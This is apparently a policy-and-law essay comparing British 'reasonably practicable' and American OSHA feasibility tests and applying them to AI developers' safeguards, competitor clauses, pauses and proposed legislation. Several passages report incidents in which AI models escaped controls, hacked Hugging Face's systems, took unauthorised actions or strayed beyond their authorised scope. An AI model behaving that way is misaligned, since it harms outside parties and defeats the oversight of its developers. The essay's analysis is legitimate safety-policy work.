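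Even where no limit applies, inspectors usually start by comparing what an employer does with "good practice" rather than with a calculation. Good practice means the standards that HSE has recognised as satisfying the law. HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* (2003) lists possible sources, including official guidance, technical standards, trade association advice and sometimes an industry's unwritten but established practice. The strongest are Approved Codes of Practice. An employer that follows such a code has done enough on the matters it covers, and an employer that doesn't must show that it complied with the law in some other way. Other good practice has less legal force. According to Wangmo, the nuclear regulator stressed in 2026 that good practice is a regulatory concept and that no law prescribes it.

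HSE recently set expectations of this kind for engineered stone, a kitchen worktop material that can be high in silica. HSE's *Work Right* (2026) announced guidance for everyone who cuts, grinds or polishes it. According to HSE, dry cutting can expose workers to five to ten times as much silica dust as wet cutting. HSE plans more than 1,000 inspections in a year. A small workshop cannot defend dry cutting by saying that its competitors do it, and the same guidance applies to those competitors.

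HSE does not let an employer use a cost-benefit analysis to avoid relevant good practice, unless the employer has an alternative that is clearly at least as effective. If HSE recognised ventilation as good practice in foundries, a new foundry could not refuse to install it by showing that the cost was 23 times the benefit. An existing foundry would have a stronger case for refusing, because it has to adopt current good practice only as far as is reasonably practicable.

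Competitors that take a precaution can therefore increase what the law requires of a firm that does not. They show that the precaution works and what it costs, and once it is established across the industry, HSE may recognise it as good practice. HSE tells its staff not to enforce a stricter standard merely because some employers have chosen it, and to wait until HSE has evaluated it. OSHA has more power here, since the D.C. Circuit allows it to require what only the most advanced plants have achieved.

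### Whether rivals can lower the demand

Careless competitors do not lower the legal requirement in the same way. HSE warns employers that even a universal practice may fall short of the law. HSE accepts an industry's practices as good practice only if it is satisfied that they take proper account of risk, cost and technical feasibility, and that they rely as much as possible on engineering controls and as little as possible on protective equipment. If every British foundry gave its workers masks but no ventilation, each could still be breaking the law.

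However, HSE accepts that a firm that has gone beyond good practice may drop back to it, and sets no condition on the firm's reasons. The firm could do so because cheaper rivals were taking its customers. In that case competition reduces workers' protection, but only to the accepted minimum.

Competition may also keep the minimum from rising. HSE defines good practice by seeking consensus among employers, trade associations, unions and others. If no firm has tried a new control, employers can truthfully say that nobody knows what it would cost or how well it would work. HSE also suggests that inspectors look at the disproportion factor used for similar hazards in the same industry, so past leniency can influence later decisions. An industry could therefore improve slowly for years even though no firm could cite its rivals as a defence.

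This is most likely with a new technology, for which there may be no good practice yet. HSE then expects an employer to follow whatever existing practice fits, look for further measures, and take them unless it can show gross disproportion. The fact that competitors do without a measure doesn't show what it would cost or how much risk it would remove. But with little experience of the technology, even an honest employer may find it hard to estimate the risk. HSE warns that the figures in these analyses can be wrong by a factor of three or more, so a measure that seems to cost five times its benefit may cost less than twice its benefit, and the employer would then have to take it.

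## How AI developers make safeguards depend on their competitors

A British employer cannot excuse a missing safeguard by pointing to careless rivals. Several AI developers, however, have included in their safety policies a competitor clause, a provision that lets them relax or omit safeguards because of what rival developers do. These policies list the dangerous abilities a company tests its models for, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will adopt for a model that has them. The companies write the policies themselves and have revised them often.

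### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas in which a model could cause severe harm, including biological and chemical weapons. When OpenAI announced this version in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

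OpenAI set four conditions for making an adjustment. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards, so the company would judge for itself whether it had met these conditions.

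Only a release triggers the clause, not a rival's lower prices or faster schedule. The rationale is that a safeguard prevents less harm once another company offers the same ability without one. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from a rival's model, OpenAI stops few attacks by refusing the same request.

Safeguards could still decline across the industry under these conditions. Suppose three developers adopt the same clause and block 90%, 80% and 40% of attempts to misuse their models. The first two could both drop to 41% and remain more protective than the third. The condition about overall risk ought to prevent this, but each company would judge its own change given that the third model was already available, and might conclude that it was adding little risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let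 the whole industry weaken its standards together. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause the day after the company published it.

OpenAI may also find it hard to confirm what its rivals are doing. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman wrote that the company increasingly made important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs had comparable standards. A rival's model release is public, but outsiders may not know how the rival monitors the model.

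In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI's models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The April 2025 text appears to be the latest published version. The changes OpenAI has announced since August make its safeguards stricter, whereas the clause allows OpenAI to loosen them.

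### Anthropic and the role of a lead

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used to pledge that it would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, though its policy warned that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not keep similar ones. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

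A company that is well ahead can pause and still be first when it resumes. Under the new policy, a company level with its rivals does not have the same duty to pause, even if its safeguards are just as inadequate. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes two reasons for the change. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would be less able to do safety research. It also thought the old policy discouraged honesty, because declaring that a model had reached a higher level of capability would have required Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. This second problem affects any company that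 decides when its own rules apply, whatever its rivals do. An outside evaluator could have reduced it without Anthropic giving up the pledge.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now begins with recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own plans. An appendix contains Anthropic's commitments related to competitors. Version 3.4, in effect from 8 July 2026, kept both the recommendations and the appendix. Separating the recommendations from the plans makes it clearer what Anthropic will do by itself, but measures that it only recommends may not bind any developer.

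### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The latest version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1, dates from April 2026. According to ConductAtlas, Google DeepMind acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. For instance, guarding its own model prevents less harm if thieves can steal an equally capable one from a company with weak security. This is a reason to want common rules, but it does not itself permit Google DeepMind to relax its safeguards. In version 2.0, from February 2025, however, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

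Meta promised in its *Frontier AI Framework* to stop development and take further measures listed in a table if a model reached the critical risk threshold and Meta could not mitigate the danger. In April 2026, Meta replaced that document with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, in which the corresponding sentence includes the measures in the table but no longer mentions stopping. The new wording is less clear, but it does not prove that Meta has ruled out stopping.

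Meta also sets its thresholds for weapons by how much a model would help someone carry out an attack. If it compares that help with what people can already do using rivals' models, a rival's careless release makes Meta's next model look less dangerous. A company's safeguards can therefore depend on its competitors even when its policy does not mention them.

In its framework of 30 June 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI (2026) wrote that it may change its approach as it gains experience, and that it expects significant changes as its models improve. Wording this general could let xAI respond to competition without the public acknowledgement that OpenAI promises. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most developers use similarly general phrases, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", for major steps like pausing development.

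### Four claims about competition

OpenAI's clause and Google DeepMind's remark are both about how much good a safeguard does when rivals lack it. Developers usually give other reasons why it is hard to slow down, and each reason needs different evidence.

A safeguard may cost too much. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (Mynavi News, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and related work, and is transferring more than 100 others. A developer with no rivals would still bear these costs, so they are a competitive problem only if other developers can avoid them.

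A safeguard may also delay a model. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed until they met the stricter requirements for training. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes her as saying that this would take "as long as it takes". OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new processes slow the pace of releases. A delay postpones income, but the developer can still earn much of it later if its customers wait.

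Customers who don't want to wait may switch to a rival. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 came "at a real competitive cost", but they gave no figure. OpenAI was also short of computing capacity that month. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because so many people were using Astra. A company with more customers than it can serve may lose fewer sales from a short delay, although it could still fall behind technically.

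Competition can also reward caution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he claims that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is his own account of a policy he favours, but it is plausible where companies compete for a small number of researchers who care about safety.

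The remaining claim is that slowing down would give the lead to someone less careful. Unlike the others, it concerns danger to the public rather than the developer's income. Its strength depends on who would take the lead. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, although OpenAI did better on risk assessment. The index gave failing grades to xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral. So Anthropic has a stronger argument if it expects xAI to overtake it than if it expects OpenAI to.

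Amodei is especially worried that authoritarian states will build powerful AI first. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote that leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic led its nearest American rival by three months, a six-week delay would use up about half of that lead, but only about 12% to 23% of a six-to-twelve-month lead over Chinese developers. On these figures, a short delay is much more likely to put another American company ahead than a Chinese one, though repeated delays could change that.

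Amodei admits that a leading company speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence while its own safety practices are still inadequate. A developer that cites its better safeguards to justify keeping up therefore has to show that they outweigh the harm from the extra speed.

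### Slowing down alone

In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao (Fortune, 2026). According to The AI Daily Brief's summary, they argued that competitive pressure prevents any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

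Within about five weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed pauses of their own. During tests of cyber capabilities in July, OpenAI's models escaped their controls and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. According to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions.

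OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, links the pause to a series of incidents, including one in which an AI agent reached a public chatbot service during a training task. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

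These decisions show that a leading developer can stop important work for weeks without waiting for its rivals. They are weaker evidence of what it costs to protect the public. Customers have good reason to avoid an agent that exceeds its instructions, and another attack on an outside company could have been very expensive for OpenAI. The company may therefore have spent some of the delay fixing a faulty product, which it would have done even with no concern for anyone else's safety.

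Anthropic's next delay is better evidence, because the company says no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend) and to protect it from theft. The company is continuing smaller research projects, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also put new frontier releases on hold until it gets better at detecting misuse.

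Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", but nobody can yet tell how much business will be lost as a result. Starting pretraining six weeks late does not necessarily delay the finished model by six weeks. Google has released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker, and claims the latest ranks first on an index of coding agents. Google may have gained from its rivals' caution, or it may simply have released the models on schedule.

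Anthropic was also in an unusually good position to wait. In September, Karpf (2026) wrote in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race, had recently had two consecutive profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks Amodei may well be sincere, but objects to letting the industry police itself. A developer that is behind and losing money might find it much harder to wait the same six weeks.

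### Slowing down together

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In September both companies moved towards coordination. Siddiqui reported on 11 September that Altman had talked to staff at a meeting about a voluntary pause with rival labs, though he might struggle to get the labs to agree.

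The next day Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for others. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei argued that coordination would give developers time for safety work without giving up commercial advantage. Altman supported pacing and said that the shift towards safety would be worth the sacrifice, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

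Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example supports the view that companies can act separately, but it shows only that Meta was willing to delay one model, and Meta's own chief scientist had signed the July statement.

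Companies that want to slow down together also face a legal problem, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. Lawfare argues that this legal uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating on safety. It quotes a leading developer as expecting to slow or temporarily pause if others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A promise like that can leave every company waiting for the others to go first, and the obvious solution is an explicit agreement.

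On 30 November Amodei asked for legislation instead. Among other things, he wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor, so that people have time to study the more capable model. Anthropic is trying out a voluntary wait of 14 days, about a sixth to a quarter as long, with an exception for safety research. The difference may partly reflect caution about an untested rule, but it also suggests how much less Anthropic is prepared to do while its rivals remain free to go ahead. Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As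 Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards each time their models pass an agreed level of capability, so that being more careful doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. They suggest measuring capability mainly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other tests. They left open how anyone would enforce the requirement.

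According to InfoCom, Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs and miss some improvements, such as those from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI calculated its published figures with internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them. Unless developers find a measure that their rivals can check, a company that keeps to a shared limit cannot reliably know whether the others have too.

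## The two tests applied to AI developers under competition

A law that bound every developer would remove developers' doubt about what their rivals were doing, but lawmakers would still have to decide how much safety to require. The American and British workplace tests lead to different answers, and the difference depends partly on which rivals the law covers.

Suppose five companies build the most capable AI models. Three are American, each with revenue of $20 billion a year and a profit of $2 billion. The fourth is also American, but has revenue of $2 billion and loses $500 million a year, which its investors cover. The fifth is based abroad and has revenue of $10 billion and a profit of $1 billion. Each releases one major model a year. A new safeguard would cost each company 2% of its revenue every year and delay each new model by six weeks.

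*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) recommends the British test of reasonable practicability for AI as a way round a problem in ordinary risk assessment, which combines the probability of an accident with its severity. The severity of an existential catastrophe looks infinite, however unlikely the catastrophe is. But the British test helps only if someone puts a finite value on the catastrophe. Otherwise no cost could be grossly disproportionate, and a developer would have to take every precaution it could think of. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) applies the same test to the use of neural networks and other complex models in safety-critical work, which is a different problem from regulating the companies that build frontier models.

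OSHA's test seems to have attracted less interest. The nearest argument is in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), which concludes that compliance costs "seem bearable" because only a handful of relatively well-resourced developers build these systems. The paper gives this as a reason to require safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but it does not make affordability the limit of what the law may demand. The arguments about the five developers are therefore extrapolations from workplace law, except for those with a named author.

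### When the rule binds all five

Under the American test, a regulator would start with the safeguard's total cost to all five developers, which is $1.44 billion a year, or about 22% of their combined profit of $6.5 billion. This exceeds both of OSHA's screening thresholds, so the regulator would have to look more closely. But customers have no unregulated rival to turn to, and the developers could probably recover most of the cost by raising prices about 2%. The industry would survive even if they could not, because they would lose a smaller share of their profit than the copper smelters whose lead limit the D.C. Circuit upheld in 1991.

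The delay would hardly affect the developers' relative positions. If each holds back its next model for six weeks, the models still come out in the same order, and most customers wait because nobody offers anything newer. The rule would have to apply to each model separately, though, because a six-week ban on all releases would hurt a developer that was about to launch but not one that had launched the week before.

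A rule that applies to all developers therefore addresses most of their objections about cost, delay and departing customers. They may earn less, but their rivals do not gain at their expense. The safeguard also does not help a less careful company take the lead, because that company has to adopt it too.

The poor developer may still fail. The safeguard costs it only $40 million a year, but at its usual rate of loss it also loses about $58 million in the six weeks before its new model can earn anything, and its investors may refuse to cover that. Being poor would not be enough to excuse it under either test. In America it looks like a marginal firm, because it has less than 3% of the industry's revenue.

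The poor developer could better argue that its loss might leave too few competitors. The D.C. Circuit suggested an exception for a firm whose loss would wreck its industry's competitive structure. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that concentration did not seem to be a problem in AI, and pointed to "at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026). Even if five labs are enough for competition, four might not be. But any of the five could make this argument, and a rule that excused them all would protect nobody.

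With so few companies, the regulator could examine each one's finances, as OSHA did for the four primary lead smelters. The poor developer was losing $500 million a year before the rule, so it would have trouble showing that the rule caused its losses.

Some people worry about the opposite, that regulation will protect the leading companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies, said in September 2026 that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request both regulation and an antitrust exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also accused Silicon Valley incumbents of trying to shape the rules. A safeguard that costs 2% of revenue gives the rich developers little advantage. But if it cost $400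 million regardless of the developer's size, the poor one would spend a fifth of its revenue on it. Under the American test, the regulator at least has to investigate this.

### When the foreign developer escapes the rule

Now suppose the law binds only the four American developers. The foreign developer can then charge 2% less and release its model six weeks earlier. Under the American test, a regulator would treat this like competition from imports and ask how many customers the American developers would lose. The price difference may matter little if the models differ much in ability, and the foreign developer may not have enough chips to serve many more customers. How much the six weeks matter depends on how far the foreign developer is behind the American ones.

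Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average and by at least four, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress. A six-week wait is about a fifth of the average gap. If the American developers keep working on their next models while they wait, they stay six weeks behind their original schedule. But if each wait also delays the next model, five waits would use up the average lead. Even one wait could do serious harm to a developer whose rival is already level. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the median model to top Epoch AI's capability index stayed there for only about seven weeks.

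The four American developers would probably survive the loss of some customers, so the rule would be feasible. They might also object that a less careful foreign company could take the lead. The American test excludes this objection because it concerns danger to the public, not the industry's finances. Under the British test it should arguably count, since a precaution that moves a danger from one company to another removes less risk than it seems to. But the developer would have to prove that a six-week wait would put the foreign company ahead and that this would be more dangerous. Without that burden, any developer could use the argument. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going.

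Congress could reduce the foreign developer's advantage by covering every developer that sells its models in the United States. The foreign developer would then have to comply to keep its American customers. It could still ignore the rule elsewhere, and American law would have little effect on a model it had published abroad for anyone to download. Binding all five everywhere would require an agreement between governments.

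### When one developer has to decide alone

Without a standard, the American test requires nothing of any of the five. Before an agency can issue one, it needs authority over the industry and then has to finish a rulemaking. OSHA's standards took more than seven years on average. At that pace, a rulemaking begun in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, would produce a rule in 2030.

A British-style duty would apply to each developer from the day the law took effect, and no developer could refuse a precaution just because its rivals had not taken it. Section 3 of the British Act already requires employers to protect the public from the risks of their business so far as is reasonably practicable, but whether this covers harm that a released AI model does to strangers is untested. OSHA has the power to protect only workers, so Congress would have to pass a new law to use either test for the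 public's benefit.

The British calculation can be difficult because the cost of a delay depends on what customers and rivals do. Suppose one of the rich developers has a new model that would earn $100 million a week for a year, and a safeguard costs $400 million and delays the release by six weeks. If customers wait, the developer receives the same $5.2 billion six weeks later, which costs it about $21 million at HSE's rate of 3.5% a year. But unlike the oil in HSE's example of an offshore platform, a model does not keep its value. If a rival's next model replaces it on the same date as it would have without the delay, the developer loses six weeks of income for good, or $600 million. The total cost is $421 million in the first case and $1 billion in the second.

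To estimate the benefit, suppose that the safeguard reduces the chance of a disaster that would cause $2 trillion of harm, and that the risk is low enough for British law to tolerate at all.

| Reduction in the yearly chance of disaster | Yearly benefit | Cost divided by benefit if income is delayed | Cost divided by benefit if income is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $2 billion | 0.2 | 0.5 |
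| 1 in 10,000 | $200 million | 2.1 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | 21 | 50 |

With a disproportion factor of 3, the developer must adopt the safeguard if it reduces the risk by 1 in 1,000, and may omit it if the reduction is 1 in 100,000. For a reduction of 1 in 10,000, it must adopt the safeguard if it can still earn the income later, but may omit it if the income is lost permanently. So the answer can depend on whether a lost lead counts as a cost, which British law has not settled. A fair method would calculate the cost as if every rival subject to the law had also adopted the safeguard, so that no company could use the others' neglect as an excuse. The developer could then count only the customers it lost to the foreign company.

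The risk estimate can matter even more. There is no long record of AI disasters to base the odds on, and honest experts could easily disagree by a factor of ten. In Britain that uncertainty counts against the developer, which has the burden of proof. In America it helps the industry until the agency shows a significant risk, but after that the agency does not have to put a dollar value on the disaster.

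The British test can also give an advantage to developers that are optimistic about risk. A careful developer that believes the safeguard reduces the risk by 1 in 1,000 has to adopt it, and may lose $1 billion, or half its yearly profit. A rival that sincerely believes the reduction is 1 in 100,000 may do nothing and take the first developer's customers. Inspectors could challenge the rival's estimate, but its model might be on sale before they had finished examining the estimate. A common standard would require both developers to adopt the same safeguard.

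OpenAI's competitor clause rests on the different claim that a safeguard does less good once a rival offers the same ability without one. Under the British test, this lowers the safeguard's benefit, and a developer should be able to rely on the claim to the extent that it is true. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, about four months behind the best closed ones. A safeguard against misuse might therefore do most of its good in the first four months. That would cut a $200 million benefit to about $67 million, and the developer could omit the safeguard even if it only delayed the developer's income. A common rule would remove this argument only if it also bound the publishers of the open-weight models. The claim is much weaker for accidents in which a developer loses control of its own model, because another company's runaway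 agent does not make that developer's model any safer.

### When the danger is greater than the industry

OSHA almost never has the power to end an industry. This limit is harder to defend for AI than for dust, because an AI disaster could kill people who neither work for the developers nor buy anything from them. Suppose the five developers' models created a 1 in 100 chance each year of the $2 trillion disaster, and the only effective safeguard would close all five companies. The expected harm would be $20 billion a year, about three times the industry's profit. Customers would also lose whatever the models were worth to them, so closing the industry might still be the wrong choice. But the American test would rule out closure without comparing the expected harm with what the companies and their customers would lose.

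Judge Gibbons's suggested exception for extremely dangerous activities would probably not apply to AI developers, since he had in mind only activities with little social value. Under the British test, an activity that poses an intolerable risk must stop, whatever the cost. This is the strongest reason to prefer the British test for the worst dangers, though developers would surely dispute that their models came anywhere near posing such a risk.

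### A common minimum with a further duty

Congress could combine the tests. Every developer would have to meet a common minimum, including safeguards that the industry as a whole could afford, and take further precautions against the dangers of its own models unless the cost was grossly disproportionate. Workplace law already does something like this in the United States, with OSHA's standards and the general duty clause, and in Britain, with good practice and the wider duty.

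Suppose all five developers meet the minimum, and one of the rich ones then finds that its newest model can break into other companies' systems. For $50 million a year, it could buy monitoring that would greatly reduce the danger. Its rivals' models cannot yet break into systems, so it is irrelevant that they have not bought the monitoring. The developer has to pay the $50 million alone, but its rivals already share the much larger cost of the common safeguard, so it is less exposed to competition than it would be under the British duty by itself.

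The further duty could help the regulator update the minimum. *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests that regulators use developers' safety cases to identify best practices, which they could turn into precise rules for later systems with similar capabilities. Rulemaking might go faster because some developers would already be using the precautions and know what they cost.

However, a developer that looked hard for dangers would find more that it had to fix, so developers could save money by not looking. The minimum should therefore include testing, and someone other than the developer should check that testing. The government would also need the power to stop an intolerably dangerous model, whether or not the industry could afford that.

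Senate negotiators discussed a similar combination in September 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that they wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. A duty of care usually requires only reasonable care, so it could demand less than the British test, which can require a precaution even if it costs more than it is worth.

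### Laws already on the books

The EU AI Act comes closest to binding all five developers, because it covers companies that offer their models in the European Union wherever they are based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale threats to public safety. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue. The maximum fine for one of the rich developers is $600 million, more than the safeguard costs in a year.

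A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out one way to comply with the Act. Developers that sign it commit to deciding in advance what level of risk is acceptable, and to going ahead with a model only if its risk is within that level. Meta declined to sign. It must still obey the Act but has to show that it complies in some other way, much like a British employer that does not follow an approved code. Developers share a duty more than a standard, because each proposes its own limit and two companies could choose different ones.

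California's SB 53 leaves even more to the developer. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. According to CalMatters, a large developer must also implement its framework. But the developer decides what goes into it. If the framework contains a competitor clause, the developer could probably relax a safeguard under that clause and still comply with the framework. In the findings of California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025), lawmakers acknowledged that safety would depend partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That is close to the British idea, but the findings impose no duty.

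New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature first passed in 2025 would have banned each developer, whatever its rivals did, from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor replaced the ban with requirements much like California's. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office groups Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as a closely related statute on frontier safety.

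President Trump and six technology companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an outside evaluator and oversight by a board committee. Kumari's *US AI accord* reports that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. In the example, the poor developer could sign the accord and still decide that it could not spare six weeks.

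### Who could bind every American developer

No US body can now set safeguards that every frontier developer must adopt. A June 2026 executive order lets the government examine new models before release, but participation is voluntary, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). States can set binding rules for companies that do business there, though so far they have mostly regulated disclosure. Congress could give a federal agency the power to set safeguards for every developer. On 16 September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports urged senators to let the government set binding standards and to leave states free to add more. Less than two weeks later, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators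 could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would give a new official in the Department of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks, a small fraction of the time OSHA usually takes to set a standard. The department could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would last 90 days unless the department made a new finding.

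The bill's test for ordinary safeguards is weaker than either workplace test. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether their precautions were adequate. Rep. Trahan's office defines adequate precautions as those that ensure a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model brings benefits of $10 billion a year and has a 1.5 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing the $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $300 million a year, so the model passes, even without a $1 million safeguard that would cut that harm by two-thirds. A British developer would have to adopt the safeguard because it costs little relative to the risk it removes. Under the American workplace test, a regulator could require it because the industry can obviously afford it. The bill's definition of adequate precautions would not require such safeguards,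 though the new official might do so through the minimum requirements.

The bill also gives smaller developers lighter duties. Continuous outside assessment would apply only to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The three rich developers would presumably be covered, but the poor one would not. This protects competition, but a developer's lower revenue does not make its model less dangerous.

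Other bills would give the government narrower powers. Anthropic has circulated a draft under which the Department of Commerce would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would cover only systems offered to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), although the breach at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model.

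Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte. Her new version would let states keep stricter laws, which the original would have blocked on several subjects. Federal law would then serve as the minimum in the combined approach. But divided government makes it uncertain what can pass and when, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

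### What developers may agree among themselves

Until a law binds them, the three rich developers might want to agree to wait six weeks together. The Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust law, makes this risky. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they usually condemn agreements to restrict output without hearing any justification, and they could treat a joint delay as such an agreement.

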